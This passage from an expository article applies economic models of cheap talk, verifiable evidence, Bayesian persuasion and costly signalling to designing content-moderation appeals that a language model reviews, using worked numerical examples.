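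Authors may take some time to reach this point. Suppose that a language model restores every post whose author claims to have been quoting someone. All 300 authors who were quoting make the claim, and at first only 100 of the 700 who were not quoting do the same, so the platform's payoff is 300 − 100 = 200. The payoff falls to zero when 300 of the 700 have learned to make the claim, and to −400 when all of them have. Requiring authors to name the person quoted would not change this if nobody checked, because they could invent a name. It is then reasonable for the platform to ignore the claim, although 300 of the people it disbelieves are telling the truth.

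A fee for appealing makes little difference when every author values restoration at 1. If every appeal succeeds, all 1,000 authors pay a fee of 0.99, and none pays 1.01. At exactly 1, every author is indifferent. The platform would get 300 if only the honest authors paid, but they have no more reason to pay than the others. Economists call such spending burned money. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that burned money can make new equilibria possible, but in a setting where different types want different decisions. A fee could also separate authors if the honest ones valued restoration more. If they valued it at 2 and the others at 1, a fee of 1.5 would keep out every violation and cost the honest authors 450 in total.

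### Agents who want different decisions

The proof fails if what agents want depends on their type. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a worker, Sally, whose employer can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. If she would be bored in a job too easy for her and stressed in one too hard, she gains nothing by lying about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

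A user who asks a platform whether a draft breaks the rules often wants an accurate answer, because a later removal can count against the account. That gives the user reason to describe the draft honestly. After a removal, the same user gains only from having the post restored and has less reason to be honest. Similarly, an employer can believe applicants about whether they would rather work in sales or engineering, but not about whether they would be good at either.

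Even in Sally's first situation, the employer might ignore her. There is always an equilibrium, called a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie, because listeners normally start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker wants to be believed. A language model also starts from the usual meaning, but whether it accounts for the speaker's motive depends on its training and prompt.

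A sender can sometimes inform a receiver through talk even when the sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, gives the example of a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so the seller can honestly say which product is better for the customer, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

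Appeals offer a similar opportunity. Suppose that 500 authors have two removed posts each, that each post independently has a 30% chance of being permitted, and that the platform will restore only the one the author names. If authors want one post back and do not mind which, they have no reason not to name a permitted post when they have one. The named post is then permitted with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Restoring all the named posts brings back, on average, 255 permitted posts and 245 prohibited ones, so the platform gains 255 − 245 = 10, compared with 0 if it ignores the authors. This does not contradict the proof, because every author still gets exactly one post restored and the talk affects only which one.

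This equilibrium depends on the authors' indifference. If rule-breaking posts attract more readers, authors with one post of each kind will name the rule-breaking one. Wolitzky more generally questions equilibria in which senders must choose between equally good messages based on a truth they do not care about. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof that, in a class of games that includes the seller's, no informative equilibrium survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. It also finds that some equilibria in games with two possible truths fail when the sender cares even slightly about which is true.

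Lipnowski and Ravid's leading example needs an even more delicate balance. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be that one. Whichever is good, the think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker adopts the second reform, 1 for the first and 0 for neither. The lawmaker wants to be at least 75% sure a reform is good before adopting it. In equilibrium, the think tank always recommends the second reform when it is good, and a third of the time when it is not. The lawmaker is then exactly 75% sure after that recommendation and follows it half the time, so both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank. If the lawmaker did not randomise, all the think tank's messages would lead to the same action. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows this for senders whose payoff does not depend on the truth.

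### Interests that partly agree

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied senders who want to exaggerate, but only up to a point. They found that such a sender can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later corrected errors in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

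Suppose an employer assigns applicants to job levels from 0 to 1 and wants each applicant's level to equal their ability θ, which is spread evenly over the same scale. An applicant wants a level of θ + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the assigned level and the level it wants. If b is 0.1, the employer cannot believe exact claims, because an applicant with ability 0.5 would claim 0.6, and if the employer subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the applicant would claim 0.7.

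But two vague claims can work. Applicants below 0.3 call themselves junior and the rest call themselves senior. The employer assigns each group to the level that matches its average ability, 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two levels, so applicants below 0.3 prefer the lower level and those above prefer the higher one. Nobody gains by lying, because the only available exaggeration, from junior to senior, is too large.

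In general, the sender at the boundary θₙ between two ranges must be indifferent between them. In this example, that condition becomes

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

which makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1 the ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, and there is no room for a third. With two ranges, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, so once b reaches 1/4 the claims carry no information at all.

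Some moderation decisions are graded in this way. A film-maker may want a slightly milder age rating than the platform would choose, but not one so mild that the film reaches children whose parents will complain. The film-maker's description of the content as mild, moderate or graphic could then be informative. An author appealing a removal has no similar reason to limit exaggeration, because restoration is the author's best outcome whatever the post contains.

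### When lying has a cost

The proof's other main premise is that a false claim costs no more than a true one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, extends Crawford and Sobel's model with a cost that grows as the sender's literal claim gets further from the truth. The cost may come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

In the equilibria Kartik studies, nearly everyone exaggerates even though exaggerating is costly. The receiver expects exaggeration and discounts what people say, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than they are. Senders of low type exaggerate by different amounts, and the receiver can work out the truth from their claims. Senders of high type are limited by the top of the scale, so they all make the highest possible claim. Claims approach the truth as the cost of lying rises, and nearly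 everyone makes the highest claim as the cost falls towards zero. A recruiter sees this when every applicant claims to be an expert in spreadsheets.

The appeals procedure can still work if enough people dislike lying. Suppose that some of the 700 people who posted violations would never make a false claim and the rest lie freely. Restoring every post whose author claims to have been quoting benefits the platform only if fewer than 300 of the 700 lie, so more than 400 must be unwilling to. If 420 are unwilling, the platform gets 300 − 280 = 20.

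If instead every author of a violation loses 0.4 by lying, the result depends on whether the platform can commit. A platform that can commit can restore just under 40% of the posts whose authors claim to have been quoting. Authors of violations would then lose more by lying than they gain, so only honest authors make the claim, and the platform's payoff is nearly 120. A platform that cannot commit would restore every post if all the claims were true, and authors of violations would then start lying. In equilibrium, 300 of them lie, exactly half the claims are true, and the platform restores 40% of the 600 posts, for a payoff of 120 − 120 = 0. Commitment therefore raises the platform's payoff by almost 120, whereas it made no difference when authors lost nothing by lying.

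Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than the basic theory predicts, and laboratory work supports this. In an experiment where senders could use free messages, burn money or do both, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that senders preferred free messages. As interests diverged, these messages tended to lose their value, and high-type senders began burning money to gain credibility. Kartik's model of lying costs fitted the results best. It is less clear how reluctant people are to lie in an appeal, where the author may feel wronged and the reader may be a program.

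A reader's credulity can discourage exaggeration or encourage it, depending on what the sender wants. Kartik shows that if the receiver takes claims at face value with probability q, the sender behaves as if there were a lying cost of intensity q/(1 − q). For Sally in a graded job, this discourages wild exaggeration, because a credulous employer might give her work she cannot do. But for a sender who always wants to look as good as possible, the highest claim minimises this cost, whatever the truth. A language model that believes what authors tell it therefore encourages them to exaggerate.

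### Bayesian persuasion and the individual author

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is another well-known economic account of how an interested party can move a rational reader, and its leading example happens to use the same proportions as the appeals. A prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants correct verdicts, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation in advance and must report its result. The best design for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. After an incriminating result, the judge is exactly 50% sure of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

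Applied to the appeals, the same scheme would recommend restoring all 300 permitted posts and 300 of the 700 violations. The platform would be indifferent about following the recommendations, because restoring those 600 posts would give it a payoff of 300 − 300 = 0, the same as restoring nothing. The authors as a group would do much better, with 600 posts restored compared with none in an equilibrium where the platform restores nothing.

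The authors lack the prosecutor's commitment. The scheme must be in place before anyone knows the type, and the sender must then report the result even when it is unfavourable. An author who appeals already knows the truth when choosing the words. The 400 authors who would get an unfavourable result under the scheme would send the favourable message instead. All 1,000 appeals would then be the same, and the chance that any given post is permitted would be 30% again. In Lipnowski and Ravid's terms, the value of commitment to the sender is the difference between the two outcomes, here 600 restored posts.

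Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, where a school fixes its grading policy, or where researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, add that reputation can hold a sender, such as a respected newspaper, to its commitment. A university that certifies graduates or an agency that vets its clients' appeals might fit the model for the same reasons, but a person who appeals only once has no reputation with the platform to lose.

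The theory still sets an upper limit on the sender's gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain from a rational receiver. If a language model restores more than 600 of the 1,000 posts, more than half of the restored posts must be violations, and the platform would do better to ignore every appeal.

Experiments that use the theory's terms may not test its commitment assumption. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) define persuasion as Kamenica and Gentzkow do and train language models to persuade other language models. But during training, the sender model is given the true state before it writes, and the receiver model stays fixed while the sender improves against it. An appellant who tries drafts on a copy of the moderator's model is in much the same position.

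## Evidence that only some people can produce

In the appeals example, the platform learns nothing from claims that need no evidence, because every author can make them. It can learn from hard evidence, which only some authors can produce, even though all of them want the same decision.

*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives each type t of sender a set M(t) of messages it can send. Sending a message m proves only that the sender is one of the types whose sets contain m. In the paper's example, a pianist can prove her skill by playing a sonata, but someone who can't play cannot prove that he can't, because a pianist could also bang on the keys. The strength of evidence depends on who else could have produced it, so a house deed proves only that its holder has either owned a house or acquired a forged deed.

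### Why silence counts against the sender

Suppose an employer pays each worker what it believes their work is worth. The true value is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and every worker has a certificate stating it, which they can show or withhold.

1. If nobody shows a certificate, the employer pays everyone the average, 3. Workers worth 4 or 5 can get more by showing theirs.
2. Once they do, the silent workers are worth 1, 2 or 3, so silence earns 2. The worker worth 3 now gains by showing the certificate.
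3. Silence then earns 1.5, so the worker worth 2 shows the certificate too.
4. Only the worker worth 1 has no reason to speak, and the employer pays silent workers 1.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that it leads to the only equilibrium outcome. If the best type received less than its true value, it would gain by proving that value, so in equilibrium it must receive the full amount. No other type can then be sending the same message, and the same argument applies to the second-best type, and so on down. The receiver ends up with *sceptical beliefs*, assuming that each message came from the worst type that could have sent it.

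The argument requires the best type to gain from proving its value, but it may not gain when the receiver can only accept or reject. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 removed posts are permitted and that all 600 authors can prove it. If none of them does, the platform's best response is to restore every post, for a payoff of 600 − 400 = 200, so the 600 authors have no reason to prove anything. In another equilibrium, a sceptical platform restores only posts with proof and gets a payoff of 600.

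*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that vague but true evidence can sometimes replace the commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor needed. Suppose again that 300 posts are permitted, that 600 posts, including all the permitted ones, quote a news report, and that authors can prove any true statement about their posts. In one equilibrium, everyone who quoted a news report proves only that. The platform is then exactly 50% sure that each of these 600 posts is permitted, so restoring them all is one of its best responses. Authors whose posts are permitted could prove more, but they have no reason to, because their posts are restored anyway. The platform's payoff is 0 in this equilibrium, although it could have been 300 if the platform had insisted on full proof. A platform should therefore state what an appeal has to prove, rather than let authors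 choose which true statement to prove.

### When honest people have no evidence

Unravelling also fails if some people have nothing to show. Ronald Dye (1985) studied senders who have proof of their value with some probability and otherwise have none. Let v\* be the value that the receiver assigns to a silent sender. Anyone with proof of a value below v\* will hide it, so the silent group contains these people as well as everyone who lacks proof. In equilibrium, v\* has to equal that group's average value:

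v\* = E[v | no evidence, or v ≤ v\*].

This equation always has exactly one solution. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, illustrate such an equilibrium with a dean who wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90, while the remaining quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news keep quiet, so the dean pays a silent professor

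(0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

The dean is right on average, but the professors without evidence each lose 10 because others are hiding behind them.

People often cannot prove that they are hiding nothing. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers hedge funds that trade privately before they open to investors. A manager can leave out the early part of the trading record, and investors do not know when trading began. However long the disclosed record, they may suspect that an earlier, worse part is missing. An author who submits part of a conversation to explain a post puts the moderator in the same position. In Jiang's equilibrium, managers sometimes include poor early returns that they could have cut. If two starting dates make the record look equally good, the manager always goes back at least to the earlier one, because fewer funds have a record that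 long.

The option to hide bad results can also change what people do before they have any evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a manager who cares only about the current share price and may be able to prove how a project turned out. A safe project is worth 4, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, for an average of 3. If investors expect the safe project, they value a silent firm at 4. The manager then does better with the risky project, because she can disclose a 6 and hide a 0, so the safe project cannot be the equilibrium choice even though it is worth more on average. Applicants who may retake a test and report only their best score have a similar reason to gamble.

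### Links to the source

In the appeals example, suppose that 240 of the 300 people who wrote permitted posts can link to the source they quoted, and that nobody can forge such a link. The other 60 quoted a private message, something they heard, or a post that has since disappeared. The 700 people whose posts broke the rules have no source to link to.

The platform restores the 240 posts with links. Only 60 of the remaining 760 are permitted, so the lack of a link lowers the chance that a post is permitted from 30% to 7.9%. The platform therefore leaves all 760 down. Its payoff is 240, compared with 0 from free claims and 300 from perfect knowledge. It decides 940 of the 1,000 posts correctly, and all 60 errors are false rejections.

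Nothing those 60 authors can freely say will help them, because the other 700 can say it too. Leniency would also leave the platform worse off, since restoring the whole group would add 60 and subtract 700. The 60 need some other kind of evidence, and the platform has to decide in advance which kinds it will consider.

A real link would also prove less than the example assumes. It shows whose words they were, but Meta's policy depends on whether the author quoted them to condemn or report them. Someone who quoted an insult approvingly can also provide a link. If 100 of the 700 could do so, restoring every post with a link would yield 240 − 100 = 140. The rule is better than restoring nothing as long as fewer than 240 of them can.

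A rational reader counts a missing link against the author, but a language model may consider only what the appeal contains. It is therefore safer to state in the policy that the post stays down unless the appeal includes a link.

### When commitment adds nothing

The platform can follow this rule without having committed to it, because restoring the posts with links and leaving down the rest is also what it would choose after reading the appeals. Hart and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for what they call *evidence games*. An agent shows all or part of its evidence, and a principal, the party that decides, chooses a reward. The result requires the following conditions:

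- Every type of agent wants the highest possible reward.
- For each type there is a right reward, and the principal's payoff falls as the actual reward moves away from it in either direction.
- The agent can always reveal the whole truth, and does so when a partial truth would earn the same.
- There is a very small chance that the agent reveals the whole truth in any case.

Hart and colleagues call equilibria that meet the last two conditions *truth-leaning*. They prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as the best rule the principal could commit to.

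The dean's problem shows why. The dean would like to pay professors with bad news less than professors with none, but a professor with bad news can always pretend to have none. Professors would reveal bad news only if the dean paid them at least as much for revealing it as for staying silent, even though they are worth less. The dean could therefore learn the bad news only by committing in advance not to use it when setting pay.

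The preference for the whole truth matters because it eliminates bad equilibria. In the earlier example, the 600 users with permitted posts had no reason to prove anything because the platform restored every post. If users show their proof whenever doing so doesn't hurt them, all 600 will show it. The platform then knows that the users who stay silent broke the rules, and it stops restoring their posts.

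Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to silence. In the United States, a judge or jury may not treat a defendant's silence as a sign of guilt. Hart and colleagues argue that the law should allow this inference, since a principal gains nothing by committing to ignore it. Their model covers only how well the punishment fits the crime, so it leaves out other purposes of the right, such as protecting people from pressure to confess.

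A platform might want to make a similar promise to authors who have no link. Suppose again that 600 of the 1,000 posts are permitted, but that only 480 of their authors have links. If the platform counts silence against authors, it restores 480 posts, for a payoff of 480. If it promises to treat every silent author's post as having the original 60% chance of being permitted, it restores all 1,000, for a payoff of 200. The promise restores the posts of 120 more honest authors, but also 400 violations.

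In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) extend the result to several agents, including those who compete for one job or prize. Each agent has evidence only about itself and can show all of it, and the agents' types are independent. Commitment again adds nothing, and neither does randomness. Suppose that, by Dye's equation, an employer values a silent candidate A at 50 and a silent candidate B at 45. The best rule gives A the job unless B proves a value above 50, in which case whoever proves the higher value gets it.

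### When commitment does matter

Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives an example in which commitment makes a very large difference. A principal has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000. The agent knows the number and wants the guess to be as high as possible. The agent can prove the number if it is from 1 to 999, but can prove nothing if it is 1,000. The number 1,000 has probability 2/1001, and each other number has probability 1/1001.

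Suppose first that the principal gets 1 for an exact guess and 0 for any other. After silence, 1,000 is always the most likely number, so the principal guesses 1,000. Every agent therefore stays silent, and the principal is right with probability 2/1001. If the principal could commit to guessing 0 after silence, every agent with a number from 1 to 999 would prove it, and the principal would be right with probability 999/1001. This threat works only if the principal would still guess 0 when a silent agent's number must be 1,000.

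Now suppose instead that the principal's loss is the square of the error. Guessing 0 when the number is 1,000 then produces a very large loss, so the principal would like to raise the guess after silence, even if a few agents with low numbers stop proving them. Raising it lowers the expected loss until the guess equals the average number in the silent group. This happens at about 61.76, when the agents with numbers from 1 to 61 are silent along with the agent whose number is 1,000. This is Dye's equilibrium, and commitment cannot improve on it.

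Decisions to accept or reject are like the second case. Ben-Porath and colleagues' survey gives a general condition that covers all such decisions, provided that agents care only about the outcome and none is indifferent to it. Authors who disliked lying did not meet this proviso, because they cared about what they had said as well as whether the platform restored their posts, which is why commitment was worth almost 120 to the platform in that example.

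### Five facts and room for two

So far, authors could show all the evidence they had. In practice, an appeal form may have a length limit, and a reviewer has limited time. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, ask how a listener should interpret what a speaker chooses to show. Suppose someone who knows how ten people will vote names three who support candidate A. This suggests that A is ahead if the speaker is a friend, but it means very little if the speaker is A's campaign manager, who would have named three supporters even if the other seven were opponents. A language model may give selected evidence too much weight if it reads an appeal as if a friend had written it.

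In their main example, five independent facts are each favourable or unfavourable to the speaker with equal probability, which gives 32 equally likely cases. The listener wants to accept if at least three facts are favourable, which is true in 16 cases. The speaker can prove at most two of the favourable facts.

| The listener accepts | False acceptances | False rejections | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
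| Nothing | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Any two favourable facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two facts from {1, 2, 3} or two from {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If any two favourable facts are enough, every speaker with exactly two succeeds, and there are ten such cases. The last rule divides the facts into two groups and accepts only pairs from the same group. Any three favourable facts include at least two from the same group, so every speaker who deserves to succeed can. A speaker with only two favourable facts succeeds only if both are in the same group, which is true in four of the ten cases, three in the first group and one in the second.

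Every rule makes at least four errors. Take any speaker with exactly three favourable facts, such as 1, 2 and 3. Rejecting that speaker is an error. If the listener accepts, a speaker whose only favourable facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 could show the same evidence and be wrongly accepted. So at least one of these four cases produces an error. The same holds for each of the ten possible sets of three favourable facts. A false rejection accounts for only one of the ten, and a false acceptance of a speaker with two favourable facts accounts for at most three, because only three other facts could be added to the pair. Three errors therefore account for at most nine of the ten, so there must be a fourth.

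This argument covers rules that always give the same answer to the same evidence, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that randomizing the answer would not help either. Randomness helped with test scores because it made small improvements not worth the effort, whereas here the speaker can show a fact without any effort.

The example suggests that counting the favourable facts in a selective appeal is a poor way to judge it. The platform should first list the combinations of facts that justify restoring a post. It should then choose which short proofs to accept, so that every deserving author can supply at least one and as few others as possible can. The choice depends on the policy. If a post is permitted only when its author was both quoting and condemning a view, a link plus an earlier post by the author opposing that view is stronger evidence than two links. The groups in the example suit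 a test of three facts out of five, and they would change if some facts were more common than others or tended to occur together. Authors also need to know the rule, since someone with three favourable facts might otherwise submit the wrong two.

A platform could also publish a list of the kinds of evidence it accepts, in order of preference, and ask for the first one the author has. An author who sends the fourth kind then also reveals that they lack the first three. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a similar model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a seller has time to prove only one good feature of a product. If buyers expect to see the first good feature on an agreed list, a seller who shows the third reveals that the first two are bad.

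The platform does better still if it can choose what to see. Suppose the author names three favourable facts and the platform asks for proof of two of them, chosen at random. An author with only two favourable facts must include a false one, and passes only if the platform asks about the other two, which happens one time in three. Deserving authors always pass, so the expected number of errors falls to 10/3, or about 3.3 cases in 32. Glazer and Rubinstein explain that a random request gets the speaker to reveal more than the listener inspects.

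Their best rules are also credible, meaning that a listener who had made no commitment could still follow them in equilibrium. This no longer holds when the listener has three options, as they show with an example that fits moderation. Suppose a platform can restore a post, restore it behind a warning, or leave it down, and authors prefer these outcomes in that order. Of 1,000 posts, 400 need no warning and 600 do, and only authors whose posts need a warning have a document that reveals this. The platform gains 1 for each post it restores the correct way, loses 1 for each it restores the wrong way, and gets 0 for each it leaves down. Its best rule is to restore a post behind a warning if the author shows the document, and to leave all other posts down. The 600 authors then hand over the document, and the platform gets 600. But the 400 posts that need no warning stay down, and the platform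 would want to restore them after reading the appeals. If authors expect this, they will hide their documents, and the platform's payoff falls to 200.

### Classifiers that give no reason to withhold data

A classifier trained on past cases has a similar problem when people may leave parts of a form blank. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* uses the example of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Applicants may take either or both, so a college cannot tell whether someone who reports one score is hiding the other. If everyone had taken both, the college could reject incomplete applications, and applicants would disclose both scores, as in unravelling.

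In the paper's numerical example, scores are high or low. A college that knew every score would accept applicants with a high SAT score and those who took only the ACT and scored high. It would reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. But those applicants can hide their SAT score and look as if they took only the ACT. The most accurate rule available therefore rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score. The applicants who really did take only the ACT are in the same position as the 60 authors without links.

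The paper calls a classifier *truthful* if leaving something out never helps. Formally, f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever x′ is x with some features removed. It develops three ways to train such classifiers:

- MINCUT finds the most accurate truthful classifier when the distribution of cases is known. It labels every possible report accept or reject at the smallest total error, and never rejects a full report while accepting a shortened version of it.
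- HILL-CLIMBING trains several classifiers that each need a different set of features, and accepts applicants whom any one of them accepts.
- IC-LR is a form of logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. It codes features as positive numbers and forbids negative weights, so a blank can never raise the total.

The experiments used credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad cases. The researchers deleted 20% of the values at random to represent data that applicants really lacked, then simulated applicants who withheld whatever would hurt them. The table compares IC-LR with ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value. Both methods used all the features, with their values grouped into categories.

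| Data | Ordinary method, nothing withheld | Ordinary method, applicants withhold | IC-LR in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants withheld information, the ordinary method was about as accurate as a coin toss on two of the datasets. IC-LR prevented this but lost between 0.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy on honest data. With only four features, however, the ordinary method did about as well as HILL-CLIMBING on the Australian and Polish data even when applicants withheld information, because the values it filled in happened to count against them. The applicants were simulated and knew the classifier perfectly, so the results probably exaggerate the damage that real applicants would do.

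An operator can use the same definition to test a language model that reads appeals, by deleting one true piece of evidence at a time from an appeal and checking whether the chance of restoration ever rises. If it does, authors have a reason to withhold that evidence. The operator could remove this incentive by running the model on every subset of an author's attachments and using the most favourable result, which takes 32 runs for five attachments. Honest authors would no longer have to guess what to leave out, but the decisions would be no more accurate than those the model already makes when authors submit the most favourable subset themselves.

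### How hard it is to find the best rule

MINCUT runs quickly because applicants in its model can always report everything they have. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study the problem without that assumption. Each type can send one message from its own set. The receiver commits to a list of messages it will accept, and tries to make the right decision as often as possible.

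Either accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is right at least half the time, so the best rule can be right at most twice as often as the better of these two. Hoefer and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this factor of two is NP-hard. The problem is hard because decisions about which evidence to accept depend on one another. Accepting one kind of evidence lets in every undeserving person who has it, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which deserving people could already get in with other evidence.

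The theorem concerns the worst case, and a real appeals policy may be much easier to optimise. In the appeals example, restoring nothing is right 70% of the time, so no rule can be right more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as often. A policy that recognises a few dozen kinds of evidence is probably small enough for ordinary optimisation software. Free text is much harder to handle this way because the number of possible messages is enormous.

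The computation is easier when the receiver does not commit to a rule in advance, and Hoefer and colleagues give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium. The best equilibrium is as good for the receiver as the best committed rule, but the worst can be only half as good, and their method is not guaranteed to find the best one.

Some restrictions make the best rule easier to find. If no type has more than two messages to choose from, an efficient algorithm comes within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule. The problem can be solved exactly if every deserving type has one message that is at least as hard for undeserving types to send as any of its others. When people can submit everything they have, the complete file is such a message. A platform that removes the limit on attachments therefore avoids both the errors of the five-fact example and the hard computation. It has more to read, but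 this is a smaller burden for a language model than for a human reviewer.

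## Evidence that can be faked, and writing that has become cheap

An author who has no source to link to can sometimes create one by posting an insult from a second account, linking to it, and claiming to have been quoting it. This takes effort, and more for some people than for others, so such a link is a costly signal rather than the unforgeable evidence assumed so far. Well-written letters were also costly signals, because they took time and skill, until language models made them easy to write.

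### Why the cost has to differ

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a costly signal can be credible even when everyone wants the same decision. Suppose an employer accepts any applicant whose cover letter reaches a certain standard, and acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant. Each unit of quality takes 0.1 in effort from a strong applicant and 0.25 from a weak one, measured on the same scale. If the standard is just above 4 units, a strong applicant needs about 0.4 in effort and applies, while a weak one would need more than acceptance is worth and gives up. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, describe the same logic in hiring, where any worker could improve their chances with more effort but only the abler ones find it worthwhile.

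The unit cost is c₁ for strong applicants and c₂ for weak ones. The standard must be above 1/c₂ to keep out the weak and below 1/c₁ to let in the strong, which is possible only if c₁ is less than c₂. At the lowest standard that works, strong applicants spend c₁/c₂. If the costs are equal, any standard that deters weak applicants also deters strong ones, which is why a fee for appealing could not separate authors who all valued restoration equally.

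The employer does not need to commit to a rule in advance here, because after reading the letters it wants to accept exactly the people who met the standard. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that when higher types have lower marginal costs, some equilibrium matches every decision to the agent's type, and commitment cannot make those decisions more accurate.

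A writing tool that lowers everyone's costs does not necessarily weaken the signal:

| | Unit cost, strong applicant | Unit cost, weak applicant | Lowest standard that separates them | Spent by each strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 0.1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Tool cuts both costs by 90% | 0.01 | 0.025 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Tool helps weak applicants more | 0.02 | 0.025 | 40 | 0.8 |
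| Tool makes the costs equal | 0.02 | 0.02 | None | – |

If the tool cuts both costs by the same proportion, letters become ten times better and nothing else changes. In practice, there is a limit to how good a letter can be. If the employer cannot tell a letter of 20 units from one of 40, the employer cannot enforce a standard of 40.

In the third row, the tool cuts the effort per unit of quality by 80% for strong applicants, yet their total effort doubles because they need many more units to stand out. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same effect in a fuller model, where AI saves everyone effort but saves the less able more. Welfare can fall even though the employer still learns who is able. If standing out takes more effort than it is worth, both groups may send the same letter and receive the same assessment. Vaccari also shows that a company selling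 the tool can profit by improving it for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then buy more help to stay ahead.

### Forged links

Suppose again that 240 of the 300 authors whose posts are permitted have a genuine link, which they can send at no cost. The other 60 do not forge one. Each of the 700 authors whose posts are violations can now forge a link, and their forging costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Restoration is worth 1 to every author, and the platform cannot tell a forged link from a real one.

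Let q be the probability that the platform honours a link by restoring the post. A forged link is then worth q, so the authors who forge are those whose cost is below q. They make up a share q/2 of the 700, or 350q people. The platform's payoff is

240q − 350q².

If the platform honoured every link, 350 people would forge and the payoff would be 240 − 350 = −110, so it would do better to ignore links. But if it ignored links, nobody would forge them, and it would want to honour them all. In the only equilibrium, exactly 240 people forge and q = 240/350, or about 0.69. Half of all links are genuine, so the platform is indifferent about honouring them and its payoff is 0, no better than if authors could not send links at all.

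A platform that can commit maximizes the payoff by choosing q = 240/700, or about 0.34. Only 120 people then forge.

| | Chance that a link succeeds | Forgers | Permitted posts restored | Violations restored | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 0.69 | 240 | 165 | 165 | 0 |
| With commitment | 0.34 | 120 | 82 | 41 | 41 |

The platform gains about 41, but honest authors lose heavily, since it restores only half as many permitted posts as before. A platform that cared more about wrongly silenced users than about restored abuse would choose a higher q. The platform would also find it hard to keep to the committed rule. Two thirds of the links are genuine, so once the appeals are in, honouring all 360 would yield 240 − 120 = 120. If authors expected the platform to honour every link, more of them would forge.

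The value of commitment depends on how hard it is to forge evidence. If the cost of forging a link ranged from 0 to 6, the platform's best policy would be to honour every link, with or without commitment, and its payoff would be 123. Commitment adds the most, about 60, when the cost ranges from 0 to about 2.9. If better tools made forgery easy for almost everyone, reducing the range to between 0 and 0.2, a committed platform would honour about one link in 29 and gain only 4.

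### Committing to underreact

Frankel and Kartik prove a general result of this kind for decisions that vary by degree, such as a search ranking or the size of a scholarship. The decision maker wants the decision y to match some true quantity η, such as a website's relevance. It sees only a measure x, which the agent can inflate, and follows the rule y = βx + β₀. The number β is how strongly the decision responds to the measure. Agents respond in turn, so that

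x = η + mβγ,

where m is how easy the measure is to manipulate and γ is the agent's skill at gaming it or willingness to do so. If every agent had the same γ, the decision maker could subtract the manipulation and recover η exactly. Information is lost because γ varies, so a high x may come from a relevant website or from one whose owner is good at search engine optimisation.

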